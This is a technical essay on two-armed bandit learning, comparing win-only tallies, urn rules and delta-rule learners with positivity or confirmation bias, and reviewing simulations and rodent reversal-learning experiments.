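So under this prior, wins are no more informative than losses. Counting wins works better than counting losses only because a player who counts wins can improve their result by choosing more randomly, and a player who counts losses cannot.

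### What the comparison leaves out

Each strategy in the family ignores either all losses or all wins. The full accumulator counts both equally and averages 12.36 wins, well above both winners. The search therefore gives a player a reason to count wins if they can count only one kind of outcome, but no reason to weight wins and losses unequally if they can count both.

Whether limited resources would prevent a player from counting both wins and losses depends on the resource. The accumulator, which counts both, has a program of 15 pieces, four more than the reward-only softmax program, so a strong enough preference for short programs would rule it out. But the accumulator needs less memory. By the last choice of a 20-trial game, the lead in wins can be any whole number from −19 to 19, so the reward-only player needs 39 memory states, while 21 are enough for the accumulator. The reward-only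 player also needs a source of randomness, but doesn't have to update the tally after a loss, which happens on about two trials in five.

The result also does not carry over directly to a delta-rule learner with α− = 0. A tally of wins can grow without limit and can leave the player stuck on one arm, but a delta-rule estimate cannot exceed 1. Under softmax choice with a fixed inverse temperature, the delta-rule learner keeps pulling both arms, so both estimates eventually approach 1 and it chooses almost at random.

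### Which arm does the player settle on?

In a long game, the player who uses softmax choice on a tally of wins settles on one arm for good. Each win on an arm makes the player less likely to try the other. After ten wins in a row on one arm, the chance that the player tries the other next is about 1 in 22,000. We can calculate the chance that the player settles on the better arm in a few steps.

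Let R = p1/p2, and let d be arm 1's lead in wins. The odds of choosing arm 1 are e^d to 1, so the odds that the next win comes from arm 1 are Re^d to 1. Losses don't change the lead and only delay the next win, so we can leave them out of the calculation.

Let u(d) be the chance that the player finally settles on arm 1 when its lead is d. The next win moves the lead up or down by one, so u(d) is an average of u(d + 1) and u(d − 1), weighted by those odds. Rearranging gives

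u(d + 1) − u(d) = [u(d) − u(d − 1)] / (Re^d)

This equation links each step in u to the one before it. The step from a lead of −m to a lead of 1 − m is proportional to

R^m e^(−m(m − 1)/2)

The steps add up to 1, because u rises from 0 when arm 1 is far behind to 1 when it is far ahead. The game starts at d = 0, and the steps up to that point are those with m = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The chance of settling on arm 1 is therefore the sum of these terms over m ≥ 1, divided by their sum over all integers m.

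For arms that win 80% and 40% of the time, the ratio of the win rates, R, is 2. The sum over m ≥ 1 is 3.91 and the full sum is 5.11, so the player settles on the better arm in 77% of games. The percentage is the same for arms that win 20% and 10% of the time, because only the ratio matters. For arms that win 90% and 80% of the time, R is 1.125 and the percentage falls to 55%.

The table compares this with how often a player using the rules from earlier sections chooses the better arm in the long run, as a share of trials. For the reward-only rule, the share is the fraction of games in which the player settles on the better arm.

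| Win probabilities | Reward-only softmax | Win-stay lose-shift | Accumulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | 55% | 67% | 60% |
| 80% and 40% | 77% | 75% | 100% |
| 60% and 40% | 66% | 60% | 100% |
| 40% and 20% | 77% | 57% | 75% |
| 20% and 10% | 77% | 53% | 57% |

Early luck has a lasting effect because even a small lead is hard to reverse. When R = 2 and the worse arm leads by one win, the odds that it also gets the next win are e/2 to 1, a probability of about 58%. The better arm is more likely than not to get the next win only if it trails by less than ln R. It can usually recover from a two-win deficit if it wins nine times as often as the other arm, but not if it wins only twice as often.

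Averaging over the uniform prior takes one more step. The ratio r of the smaller win probability to the larger is itself uniform between 0 and 1, and independent of the larger one. The long-run normalised value is therefore

2 ∫ (1 − r)(2u − 1) dr

where the integral runs from 0 to 1 and u is the chance of settling on the better arm when R = 1/r. Numerical integration gives 0.72, which corresponds to a reward of 0.62 per trial, compared with 0.59 for win-stay lose-shift. The result differs greatly between rich and poor environments:

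| Kind of game | Win-stay lose-shift | Reward-only softmax | Accumulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both arms above 1/2 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| One above, one below | 0.61 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Both arms below 1/2 | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| All games | 0.545 | 0.72 | 0.895 |

A player who ignores losses eventually does better than one who counts both wins and losses when both arms are poor, but does much worse than players using either of the other rules when both arms are good. This fits Cover and Hellman's result for small memories, which favoured counting only wins when the arms are poor and only losses when they are good.

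The advantage with poor arms takes time to appear. In 20 trials on arms that win 20% and 10% of the time, the player sees about three wins, which is too few for the tally to affect their choices much.

### Choosing less sharply

A lower inverse temperature makes the player less likely to settle on the wrong arm. With an inverse temperature of β, the terms in the sums become R^m e^(−βm(m − 1)/2). At β = 0.1, the chance of settling on the better arm rises from 77% to 99% when the arms win 80% and 40% of the time, and from 55% to 65% when they win 90% and 80% of the time. But the player then learns very slowly, and even when one arm leads by five wins, they pick the other on 38% of trials. A value of β that works well over thousands of trials makes choices nearly random in a game of 20.

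A player who learns from losses can get stuck in the same way. *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (2017) studies softmax choice based on each arm's average reward, which losses lower. The paper proves that if the inverse temperature is always above 2 log t on trial t, there is a two-armed bandit on which the player falls short of the oracle by an amount proportional to the length of the game. Early bad luck makes the better arm look worse, and the player soon tries it too rarely to correct the mistake.

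Softmax over the reward-only tallies sharpens much faster than that. An arm's tally is its average reward multiplied by its number of pulls, so softmax over the tallies is like softmax over the averages with an inverse temperature that grows in proportion to the number of pulls. On trial 200, after 100 pulls of each arm, this inverse temperature is 100, while 2 log t is about 11.

The paper also shows that sharpening too slowly is dangerous. Even a player who knew both average rewards would pull the worse arm too often unless the inverse temperature rose at least as fast as log t divided by the difference between those averages. If the difference is less than 1/2, this minimum is above 2 log t. So a player who doesn't know the difference in advance cannot choose one steadily rising schedule that is safe for every pair of arms.

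### Can a player ignore losses without getting stuck?

Some rules that ignore losses always find the better arm eventually. Statisticians designed one for clinical trials. An urn starts with one ball for each of two treatments. For each patient, the doctor draws a ball, gives the matching treatment and puts the ball back. If the treatment succeeds, the doctor adds another ball of the same kind. If it fails, the doctor leaves the urn unchanged. The chance of choosing an arm is therefore proportional to its number of wins plus one.

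Hopkins and Posch (2003), in *Attainability of Boundary Points under Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the economists Erev and Roth used this same learning model to explain how people behave in economic experiments, so it was already a popular account of human learning even though it ignores failures. Hopkins and Posch found gaps in several earlier proofs that the model ends up choosing the best action. Those proofs relied on a theorem that doesn't apply when the player is almost certain to choose one arm, which is where a player might get stuck. Their new proof confirmed the conclusion.

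A learner can also adjust its preferences directly instead of tallying wins. *Small steps no more* (2025) analyses the gradient bandit algorithm, which keeps a preference for each arm and applies softmax choice to the preferences. If the player picks an arm with probability π and it wins, the gap between the two preferences shifts in that arm's favour by 2η(1 − π), where η is the learning rate. A loss pays 0 and changes nothing. The paper proves that, as long as the arms are not equally good, this learner's chance of picking the better arm approaches 1 at any constant learning rate, however large. (If a loss counted as −1 instead of 0, the same algorithm would learn from losses too.)

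Psychologists and engineers have also long studied a rule in which each win moves the probability of choosing that arm a fixed fraction γ of the way to 1. Lamberton, Pagès and Tarrès (2004), in *When can the two-armed bandit algorithm be trusted?*, present it as a way to divide a fund between two traders. Each day the investors check one trader and give them a larger share of the fund if they did well. If the trader did badly, the investors leave the shares unchanged, to protect the traders' motivation and confidence. Lamberton and colleagues prove that under this rule the better trader may end up with nothing.

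These rules differ in how quickly the player stops trying the other arm. The table gives the chance of trying it after a run of wins on one arm and none on the other:

| Rule | After 1 win | After 10 wins | After 100 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax on the tally | 27% | 0.005% | practically 0 |
| Fixed step, γ = 0.1 | 45% | 17% | 0.001% |
| Urn | 33% | 8% | 1% |
| Gradient learner, η = 1 | 27% | 5% | 0.5% |

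With a fixed step, each win cuts the chance of trying the other arm by 10%. The chances after successive wins form a geometric series with a finite sum, so the player can expect to try the other arm only a limited number of times, and might never try it again. *Convergence in Models with Bounded Expected Relative Hazard Rates* (2012) uses a similar argument to show that the player may choose the worse arm forever. The problem is more extreme with softmax on the tally.

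In the urn, the chance of choosing the other arm after k wins is 1/(k + 2). The sum 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + … grows slowly but without limit, so the player is certain to keep returning to the other arm. The gradient learner's chance falls at a similar rate, because when the player is already confident, 1 − π is small and each further win changes very little.

A player can ignore losses and still find the better arm if their confidence grows slowly enough. Lamberton and colleagues show that with a step of C/(n + C) on trial n, the player is certain to find the better arm only if C is no greater than 1 divided by the worse arm's win probability. The steps must therefore be smaller when the worse arm wins often, because its wins can mislead the player more quickly. A step of 1/(n + 1) is safe for any win probability.

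### How long does it take?

These guarantees are not very informative about a short game. May and Flournoy (2009), in *Asymptotics in response-adaptive designs generated by a two-color, randomly reinforced urn*, proved that the number of times the urn picks the worse arm grows in proportion to n^(p2/p1), where n is the number of trials. A formula by Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-color Randomly Reinforced Urn for Adaptive Designs*, gives the constant of proportionality. For arms that win 80% and 40% of the time, the urn picks the worse arm about 4√n times on average, or 400 times in 10,000 trials.

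The urn shifts to the better arm far more slowly when the arms are similar. If the arms win 90% and 80% of the time, the worse arm's share of trials eventually falls in proportion to n^(−1/9), so cutting that share to a tenth takes a billion times as many trials. In a two-trial game, the urn averages 1.014 wins, even fewer than the softmax rule.

Learning with a small fixed step is also slow. Suppose the arms win 80% and 40% of the time, the step is γ = 0.01, and the player is equally likely to start on either arm. The probability of ending on the worse arm is then at most about 4%, according to a bound by Lamberton and colleagues. But if the player's probability of choosing the better arm followed its average path, it would take about 550 trials to rise from 50% to 90% and would barely change in 20.

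Counting losses does not always help, either. *Adaptive Allocation Theory in Clinical Trials* describes an urn in which a success adds a ball for the treatment the patient received and a failure adds one for the other treatment. In the long run, each arm's share of the trials is inversely proportional to its loss probability. The better arm therefore gets q2/(q1 + q2) of the trials, where q1 and q2 are the loss probabilities of the better and worse arms, the same share as under win-stay lose-shift. For arms that win 80% and 40% of the time, that share is 75%, and it stays there because losses on the better arm keep adding balls for the worse one. The urn that ignores losses passes 75% after a few hundred trials and continues towards 100%.

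### A small weight on losses

A learner can also give losses a small weight, rather than ignoring them or counting them fully. *Regret bounds for Narendra-Shapiro bandit algorithms* (Gadat, Panloup and Saadane, 2015) studies such a learner. Like the investors' rule, it adjusts the probability of choosing each arm after a win, in steps that shrink over time. After a loss, it also moves the probability slightly towards the other arm.

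Without the penalty for losses, the player may settle on the worse arm for many step sizes, and the player's shortfall from the oracle then grows in proportion to the number of trials. With a suitable penalty, the player always finds the better arm. Gadat and colleagues prove that the shortfall then grows no faster than the square root of the number of trials, provided the worse arm's win probability isn't too close to 1.

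That exception arises because an arm that nearly always wins produces hardly any losses, so a player who starts on a 98% arm is rarely pushed towards a 99% one. Gadat and colleagues remove the exception by sometimes applying the small penalty after a win as well, which still pushes the player to try the other arm. In their simulations, the largest shortfall over all pairs of arms was about 0.9√n, or 90 wins in 10,000 trials.

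The weight on losses in those simulations was very small. On trial 100, if the player is equally likely to choose either arm, a loss changes the choice probabilities only about a fortieth as much as a win does, and this ratio keeps falling on later trials. A player can learn mostly from wins and still reliably find the better arm, because even a weak response to losses is enough to keep them from getting stuck on the worse one.

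## When does a higher learning rate for wins earn more reward?

A delta-rule learner that ignores losses ends up valuing both arms at close to 1. If it gives losses a low but positive learning rate, each estimate drifts towards a level that depends on the arm's win probability and the ratio of the two rates, then fluctuates around that level. The numbers below are new calculations unless a source is named.

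### Where the estimates settle

Suppose an arm wins with probability p and the learner's estimate is Q. A win raises the estimate by α+(1 − Q) and a loss lowers it by α−Q, so the average change per pull is

pα+(1 − Q) − (1 − p)α−Q

The estimate stops drifting when this is 0, at

Q* = α+p / (α+p + α−(1 − p))

With equal rates, Q* is simply p. With unequal rates it depends only on their ratio, b = α+/α−, and the effect is easiest to see in odds:

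Q*/(1 − Q*) = b × p/(1 − p)

A learner with α+ = 0.3 and α− = 0.1 therefore estimates the odds of winning on each arm at three times their true value, and values an arm that wins half the time at 0.75. Both estimates are too high, but softmax choice depends only on the gap between them. The table shows the settled estimates, with the gap in brackets.

| Win probabilities | Equal rates | α+ = 0.3, α− = 0.1 | α+ = 0.1, α− = 0.3 |
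|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | 0.20, 0.10 (0.10) | 0.43, 0.25 (0.18) | 0.08, 0.04 (0.04) |
| 60% and 40% | 0.60, 0.40 (0.20) | 0.82, 0.67 (0.15) | 0.33, 0.18 (0.15) |
| 90% and 80% | 0.90, 0.80 (0.10) | 0.96, 0.92 (0.04) | 0.75, 0.57 (0.18) |

Positivity bias widens the gap between the estimates for two poor arms and narrows it for two good ones, because estimates already close to 1 have little room to rise. The gap is widest when the two estimates are equally far above and below 1/2. For arms that win 20% and 10% of the time, this happens when the learner learns six times as fast from wins as from losses, which gives estimates of 0.6 and 0.4. For arms that win 90% and 80% of the time, the learner would need to learn six times as fast from losses as from wins.

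Cazé and van der Meer (2010), in *Adaptive properties of differential learning rates for positive and negative outcomes*, compared a learner with equal learning rates for wins and losses, one that learned more from wins and one that learned more from losses. The learner that favoured wins did best when the arms won 20% and 10% of the time, and the one that favoured losses did best when they won 90% and 80% of the time. Cazé and van der Meer attributed this to better separation between the arms' learned values.

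The benefit is small in a short game. With an inverse temperature of 5, once the estimates have settled, positivity bias raises the share of choices going to the better arm from 62% to 71% when the arms win 20% and 10% of the time. This adds 0.17 of a win over 20 trials. When the arms win 90% and 80% of the time, the same bias lowers the better arm's share from 62% to 55%.

A player also has to know which kind of environment they are in. Under the uniform prior, the average gap between the settled estimates is 0.333 when the learning rates for wins and losses are equal, and 0.296 when either rate is three times the other. Unequal rates therefore narrow the gap on average, so a player in the 20-trial game can't widen it by learning more from wins.

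### Wider gaps, noisier estimates

A larger gap helps less if the estimates also fluctuate more. On the 20% and 10% arms, the learner with rates of 0.3 and 0.1 has a gap of 0.179, but random wins and losses give that gap a standard deviation of 0.233. The ratio of the two is 0.77. (This assumes that the player keeps pulling both arms.)

For a fair comparison, a learner with equal rates should adjust as quickly as the biased one. Each pull moves an estimate, on average, a fraction λ = pα+ + (1 − p)α− of the way to its settled value. For the biased learner, this fraction is 0.14 on one arm and 0.12 on the other, so the matching equal rate is 0.13. The learner with equal rates then has a gap of 0.100 and a standard deviation of 0.132. Their ratio is 0.76, almost the same as the biased learner's.

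This is no accident. If the arms are close and the steps are small, the squared ratio is approximately

δ² / (λp(1 − p))

where δ is the difference between the win probabilities. The learning rates enter only through λ. At a given speed of adjustment, then, positivity bias stretches the gap and its fluctuations together, much as a higher inverse temperature would. A learner with equal rates of 0.13 and an inverse temperature 1.8 times as high would choose in nearly the same way.

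Cazé and van der Meer found that their result also held under ε-greedy choice, in which the player takes the arm with the higher estimate, however small the gap, except on a fixed share of random trials. The result then depends on which equal rates the biased learner is compared with. It easily beats equal rates of 0.2, the average of its own 0.3 and 0.1, which give a ratio of only 0.60. This is because poor arms mostly lose, so the biased learner mostly uses its lower rate and averages over more outcomes. Equal rates of 0.1 would do better still, with a ratio of 0.87, though they would take longer to learn.

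### When the player sees both outcomes

Confirmation bias avoids the problem with rich environments because the player also learns at the higher rate from the other arm's losses. If the player nearly always chooses the better arm, the bias multiplies the odds for that arm by b and divides the odds for the worse arm by b. With b = 3, the estimates for the 90% and 80% arms settle at 0.96 and 0.57, and those for the 20% and 10% arms settle at 0.43 and 0.04. The gap is 0.39 in both cases, about four times the true difference.

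Lefebvre and colleagues simulated games of 4 to 1,024 trials with 45 pairs of win probabilities and 361 combinations of learning rates. When choices were noisy, simulated players with a confirmation bias earned more than those with any single learning rate in all but the shortest games. When players always took the arm with the higher estimate, no biased combination earned them significantly more than the best unbiased one.

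They also compared the biased learner with one that averages each arm's outcomes, so its learning rate falls with every trial. The table gives the results for 1,024 trials, with the biased learner's lower rate fixed at 0.05.

| Inverse temperature | Best higher rate | Reward compared with the falling-rate learner |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.10 | about 0.2% less |
| 10 | 0.15 | 1.6% more |
| 5 | 0.30 | 4.6% more |
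| 3.3 | 0.35 | 5.5% more |

The best bias is stronger when choices are noisier, as one would expect if the bias works by widening the gap. But all the learners within each row had the same inverse temperature, so this doesn't answer the earlier objection that an unbiased learner might do as well by choosing less randomly.

If the bias is too strong, a player who wrongly favours the worse arm can keep favouring it. The bias multiplies that arm's odds by b and divides the better arm's by b, so the mistake can sustain itself if b² is greater than the ratio of the better arm's odds to the worse arm's. The critical value of b is 1.5 for win probabilities of 90% and 80%, and 3 for 75% and 25%. Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate of about 3 for people, which is enough to sustain a false belief about any pair of arms centred on 50% and closer together than 75% and 25%.

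A bias somewhat above the critical value can still earn more reward. Lefebvre and colleagues simulated 128-trial games with arms that won 65% and 35% of the time, for which the critical value is 1.86. They compared learners whose rates for wins and losses were 0.25 and 0.25, 0.35 and 0.15, or 0.45 and 0.05. The learner with rates of 0.35 and 0.15, a ratio of 2.3, performed best. Its false belief would value the worse arm at 0.56 and the better arm at 0.44, a gap small enough for one or two outcomes to reverse. For the most biased learner, with a ratio of 9, the false values are 0.83 and 0.17, and some of the simulated players stayed on the worse arm.

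A bias can also save time. Lefebvre and colleagues simulated players who accumulate evidence for each arm until the evidence for one reaches a threshold, which happens sooner when their estimates of the two arms are further apart. Biased players decided faster, so even a severe bias that lowered reward per trial could raise reward per minute. This advantage disappears in a game with a fixed number of trials.

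*Ambiguity and confirmation bias in reward learning* gives another reason for the bias, which applies when the player can't be sure whether an outcome was good. If an arm usually wins, an unclear outcome on it was probably a win, and a Bayesian would interpret it that way too. This reason doesn't apply to a bandit that pays exactly 1 or 0, because the player can always tell a win from a loss.

When only the chosen arm's outcome is visible, Lefebvre and colleagues found, as Cazé and van der Meer had, that a higher learning rate for wins helps on poor arms and a higher learning rate for losses helps on good ones. The best bias toward losses was milder than when both outcomes are visible, because the player rarely pulls the worse arm and its estimate stays near its starting value of 0.5.

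### Letting learners evolve

These simulations fix the inverse temperature, but Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2024), in *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, let it change along with the learning rates. Each simulated learner had five parameters: the two learning rates, an inverse temperature between 0 and 20, and two that made it repeat or alternate its choices regardless of the outcomes. A win was worth +1 and a loss −1, and learners saw only the chosen arm's outcome.

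In each generation, 1,000 learners played 160 trials. The 50 that chose the better arm least often left no descendants, the best 50 left two each, and the rest left one. Hoxha and colleagues ran this for 200 generations and repeated the simulation 100 times for each setting. In the main runs, the first generation had random parameters and there were no mutations, so selection could only pick out the best of the original 1,000 learners.

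| Win probabilities | Games | Runs that ended with positivity bias | Average α+ − α− |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 5% | 8 of 20 trials | 100% | 0.18 |
| 75% and 25% | 8 of 20 trials | 100% | 0.21 |
| 55% and 45% | 8 of 20 trials | 100% | 0.08 |
| 55% and 5% | 8 of 20 trials | 100% | 0.52 |
| 95% and 45% | 8 of 20 trials | 36% | −0.03 |
| 75% and 25% | 2 of 80 trials | 100% | 0.15 |
| 75% and 25% | 32 of 5 trials | 100% | 0.40 |

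On the 75% and 25% arms, Hoxha and colleagues also tried four starting populations, each made up of identical learners that then mutated. Three of the four started with equal learning rates for wins and losses. Positivity bias prevailed in every run, whatever the starting population. A tendency to repeat choices regardless of outcome evolved in anywhere from none to all of the runs, depending on the starting population. The exact size of the positivity bias is less informative, because a second set of runs with the same arms and game length gave an average difference in learning rates of 0.27 instead of 0.21.

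The settled values only partly predict the effect of richness. The gap between the two arms' settled values is widest when the ratio of the learning rate for wins to the rate for losses is 3.9 for the poor pair (55% and 5%) and 1/3.9 for the rich pair (95% and 45%). For the three pairs centred on 50%, it is widest when the rates are equal. This predicts a bias towards wins in the poor setting, an equally strong bias towards losses in the rich one, and none in between. The evolved differences (the learning rate for wins minus the rate for losses) were 0.52 in the poor setting, −0.03 in the rich one and 0.21 for the 75% and 25% arms. They moved in the predicted direction, but around a midpoint of roughly 0.2 instead of 0.

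Hoxha and colleagues suggest that positivity bias cancels noise by overestimating the better arm and underestimating the worse one. That description fits confirmation bias when the outcomes of both arms are visible. When only the chosen arm's outcome is visible, a learning rate three times higher for wins than for losses moves the estimates for arms that win 75% and 25% of the time to 0.9 and 0.5. Both estimates are then too high, and the gap between them narrows from 0.5 to 0.4. Something else must have favoured the bias in these settings.

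### When the better arm changes

Hoxha and colleagues also tested settings where the two arms swapped win probabilities during the 160 trials. The table shows the share of runs that ended with positivity bias.

| Timing of the swaps | 1 swap | 7 swaps | 31 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| At fixed intervals | 100% | 96% | 0% |
| Scattered around those times | 84% | 52% | 0% |
| Equally likely on any trial | 100% | 84% | 0% |

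With 31 swaps, the arms stay the same for only five trials on average. Short games alone don't explain the reversal. Separate five-trial bandits produced one of the strongest positivity biases, 0.40, while swapping the arms every five trials produced a difference of −0.29. A player starting a new bandit has no earlier estimates to correct, but after a swap they have a high estimate for the arm that has just become worse, and only losses from that arm can lower it.

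*Learning environment-specific learning rates* reports simulations that fit this account. In a stable task, a lower learning rate for losses tended to earn more reward, while the rate for wins made less difference. In a volatile task, higher rates earned more, especially a higher rate for losses.

Positivity bias still helps when swaps are rare. Woo, Balaji and Soltani (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Understanding Learning and Choice Under Uncertainty*, simulated 289 combinations of learning rates in 80-trial games with one swap halfway through. The more a combination favoured wins, the more often the learner chose the better arm. The correlation was 0.90 when the arms won 40% and 10% of the time, and 0.70 when they won 80% and 20%. These correlations exaggerate the case for a strong bias, because the combinations included learning rates for losses as high as 0.9, at which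 one loss wipes out nearly everything the learner knows about an arm. They show that a high learning rate for losses is bad, but not that the best learner is biased.

A learner that faces a mixture of environments has to compromise. When each learner had to play all nine volatile settings, positivity bias evolved even though three of the nine favoured the opposite bias. Hoxha and colleagues explain that six of the settings had few or a moderate number of swaps, and learners had more to gain there because they could choose the better arm more often.

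### Networks trained on many bandits

All these learners must use constant learning rates. Meta-reinforcement learning trains a neural network on a great many bandits, so that the network can find its own learning rule. Training adjusts the network's connections to increase the reward it earns across games. The connections then stay fixed, and the network learns about a new bandit's arms only through its internal memory of that game.

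*In-Context Learning Agents Are Asymmetric Belief Updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024) found that large language models learn more from better-than-expected outcomes than from worse-than-expected ones in tasks of this kind. The asymmetry reversed for outcomes of the option not chosen and disappeared when the task implied that the model had not made the choice itself. Language models might have picked this up from human writing, but Schubert and colleagues found similar patterns in networks they trained by meta-reinforcement learning. Hoxha and colleagues see this as support for their own result, since training across many bandits is more like evolution than like one individual's learning.

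If the networks do weight wins more heavily, this is stronger evidence than the evolved learners provide, because a network doesn't have to use constant learning rates. But a well-trained network should come close to the Bayes-optimal policy, and Godara found that fitting a model with two constant rates to a Bayes-optimal player's choices produces an apparent positivity bias, even though the player has none. An asymmetry measured this way could therefore simply reflect that the network had learned to play well.

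### What does the bias make up for?

The settings centred on 50% allow an exact test of whether favouring wins is optimal in itself or only compensates for a flaw in this type of learner. Suppose a player knows that one arm wins 75% of the time and the other 25%, but not which is which. A win on arm A is three times as likely if A is the better arm, and so is a loss on arm B. A loss on A or a win on B is equally strong evidence that B is better. Both arms provide the same information, so the player should always choose the arm that is more likely to be better, which is the one with more points under the accumulator's rule. The optimal player therefore weights wins and losses equally in these settings.

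That player chooses the better arm on about 90% of trials in a 20-trial game, while the populations that Hoxha and colleagues evolved levelled off at about 80%. The bias that prevailed in every run therefore improved on other learners of the same type, but a player keeping an unbiased tally of one number would have beaten them all by a clear margin on average.

The delta rule may explain why the bias helps. With equal rates of 0.2, a loss on an arm valued at 0.75 lowers the estimate by 0.15, but a win raises it by only 0.05. In the accumulator, one win cancels one loss. For a delta-rule learner to match this at an estimate of 0.75, α+ has to be three times α−. On an arm with a low estimate, a win changes the estimate more than a loss does, but a successful player rarely chooses such an arm.

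A lower learning rate for both outcomes would make each loss less damaging but the first few choices nearly random. The table shows the chance that a softmax player with an inverse temperature of 10 stays on an arm when the other arm is untried and both arms had starting value estimates of 0.5. In the last row, the learning rate falls from 1/3 to 1/4 to 1/5, as in Bayesian updating.

| Learner | After one win | After one loss | After two wins and a loss |
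|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates of 0.05 | 56% | 44% | 55% |
| Equal rates of 0.25 | 78% | 22% | 60% |
| Equal rates of 0.5 | 92% | 8% | 35% |
| α+ = 0.5, α− = 0.2 | 92% | 27% | 88% |
| Falling rate | 84% | 16% | 73% |

A player whose learning rates for wins and losses are equal and high reacts well to the first outcome but then abandons an arm with two wins and one loss, as in win-stay lose-shift. If the rates are equal and low, the player barely reacts. A learning rate that falls over time and a positivity bias each let the player react quickly at first and still remember earlier wins. However, the bias also makes the player stay too often on an arm that loses on the first pull.

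A higher learning rate for wins can partly substitute for a learning rate that falls over the game, but the evidence that it evolved for this reason is mixed. The Bayesian rate falls much further in a long game than in a short one, so a substitute for it should be most useful in long games. Yet the evolved difference between the rates was smallest in the 80-trial games and largest in the five-trial ones. This result isn't conclusive, because learning rates were lower overall in the longer games, and in every run the learners in the 80-trial games also evolved a tendency to repeat their choices, which would also help them stay with a good arm after an occasional loss.

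Woo and colleagues compared constant and changing learning rates on two arms that won 80% and 20% of the time and swapped win rates once. Their changing-rate learner imitates synapses (connections between neurons) that become harder to alter the more often outcomes confirm their current state. It chose the better arm more often than either a learner with a single constant rate of 0.3 or one with separate constant rates for wins and losses. The two constant-rate learners did about equally well.

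This suggests that letting the rates change earns more reward than making them unequal. However, Woo and colleagues chose the unequal rates to imitate the changing-rate learner's behaviour, and rates chosen to earn reward might have done better. The changing-rate learner's rates also became unequal during the game, with its effective rate for wins rising above its rate for losses as the synapses still in the weak state became the most likely to switch.

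A falling learning rate would not remove the benefit of the bias in every case. In simulations by Lefebvre and colleagues, a learner with a falling rate still earned less than one with confirmation bias whenever choices were noisy, because the bias made up for noise that the learner could not reduce. In the evolved populations, the inverse temperature could rise as high as 20, which leaves much less noise to make up for, so constant learning rates are the more likely cause of the bias there.

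## Do animals and people learn more from wins than from losses?

Most researchers who fit separate learning rates to wins and losses find a higher rate for wins. In simulations, this bias earned more reward when rewards were rare or the arms seldom swapped, and less when rewards were common or the arms swapped often. Learning rates are harder to determine in animals and people because researchers must infer them from choices, and a learner may stay on a losing arm for several reasons.

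### Rodents in reversal tasks

Much of the animal evidence comes from reversal tasks. The animal chooses between two levers, one of which gives a reward more often, and the experimenter occasionally swaps their reward rates without warning. In a 2016 experiment by Parker and colleagues, rodents' next choice depended on which lever had recently given a reward and hardly at all on which had recently given none. Correa and colleagues describe this as learning exclusively from reward, and compare it with the random reward-only rule that their search found.

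The animals can't have been following exactly that rule, because its tally of wins never shrinks. After a run of wins on one lever, a player using the rule would hardly ever try the other, and so would miss most reversals. *Choice-selective sequences dominate in cortical relative to thalamic inputs to NAc* used a reversal task of this kind, and its mice followed the better lever as it switched sides. An animal that does this without learning from losses must at least give its wins less weight as they get older.

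When the effect of old wins fades over time, it is hard to tell whether the animal is learning from losses. Suppose a delta-rule learner has a learning rate of 0.2 for both wins and losses. On each trial, it keeps 80% of its old estimate for the chosen lever, then adds 0.2 after a win or nothing after a loss. If its estimate for the other lever also shrinks by 20% on each trial, its preference depends only on when and where it won. A statistical analysis of its choices would then give past losses no weight, even though it learns at the same rate from wins and losses. Parker and colleagues' result is therefore consistent with either a strong positivity bias or no bias.

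Sixteen mice in the later experiment were more likely to repeat a choice after a reward than after no reward. This shows that outcomes affected their choices, but a learner that learned only from wins or only from losses could produce the same difference.

Kalhan, Magnard and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty and reward histories have distinct effects on decisions after wins*, examined responses to wins and losses separately. They analysed 396 sessions in which 14 thirsty rats pressed levers for sugar water. In some blocks of trials the two levers gave a reward 80% and 10% of the time, in others 60% and 30%, and in others 45% each. The blocks changed every 15 to 30 trials, and the rats adjusted by about the sixth trial. They were more likely to stay after a win than to switch after a loss.

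This pattern doesn't require a bias in learning either. A rat that knew which lever gave a reward 80% of the time and always chose it would stay after every loss as well as every win. The Bayes-optimal player in a fixed bandit also stays after every win and after many losses. In line with this, Kalhan and colleagues found the asymmetry strongest where the rats had most reason to stay. The rats stayed more often after wins and switched less often after losses on the better lever than on the worse one, especially in the blocks where the levers differed most. They also became more likely to stay after a win once they were six trials into a block. Kalhan and colleagues conclude that the asymmetry may be part of an adaptive strategy.

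The comparison of male and female rats shows why switching and learning need separate measures. Males switched less after losses than females did, but the fitted model gave them higher learning rates for both losses and wins. The model can combine faster learning from losses with less switching because it also lets the value of the unchosen lever decay. Suppose a rat values the chosen lever at 0.6 and the other at 0.5, and its learning rate for losses is 0.3. A loss lowers the chosen lever's value to 0.42, which would make the other lever more attractive. But if the other lever's value also decays by 20%, it falls to 0.40 and the rat still prefers to stay. The model found a fast decay after losses in the males, which can keep a rat from switching even when it learns a lot from a loss.

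### Rats that leave after a loss

Other rats respond much more to losses than to wins. In *The Memory Trace Supporting Lose-Shift Responding Decays Rapidly after Reward Omission* (Gruber and Thapa, 2016), rats chose between two feeders while a computer program searched the session for patterns in their recent choices and outcomes. When the program could predict a rat's next choice, it put the sugar water in the other feeder. The best strategy against this program is to choose at random, which wins half the time.

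Over 44,898 trials, 98 rats switched after 68.8% of losses but stayed after only 51.6% of wins, a rate not significantly different from chance. They won 46% of trials instead of 50%, so being predictable lost them about one reward in every 25 trials. They tended to switch after losses from the first day of training and kept doing so for weeks, although the computer penalized it.

The reaction to a loss was also brief. The longer a rat took to start the next trial, the less likely it was to switch, and after about seven seconds it was as likely to stay as to switch. On some days Gruber and Thapa used a longer barrier, which the rats had to walk around between trials. The rats then switched less after losses, by the amount expected from the extra delay, and won slightly more often.

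Two wins in a row at a feeder made a rat more likely to stay than one win did, but two losses in a row made it no more likely to leave than one loss, contrary to the delta rule's prediction. A preference for one side could explain part of this, because a rat that has already stayed once probably likes that feeder and so would be more likely to stay after either outcome. Still, strict win-stay lose-shift correctly predicted 60% of the choices in one group of rats, compared with 52% for a delta-rule model fitted to the same choices.

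Gruber and Thapa suggest that switching after a loss is a kind of reflex that runs alongside slower learning from reward. They expect the slower learning to take over when one feeder is more rewarding than the other. This may be why Kalhan and colleagues found the opposite pattern in rats of the same strain when the levers differed. If so, an experiment with gaps of two or three seconds between trials would detect the reflex and could miss a positivity bias in the slower learning, while one with ten-second gaps would mostly measure the slower learning.

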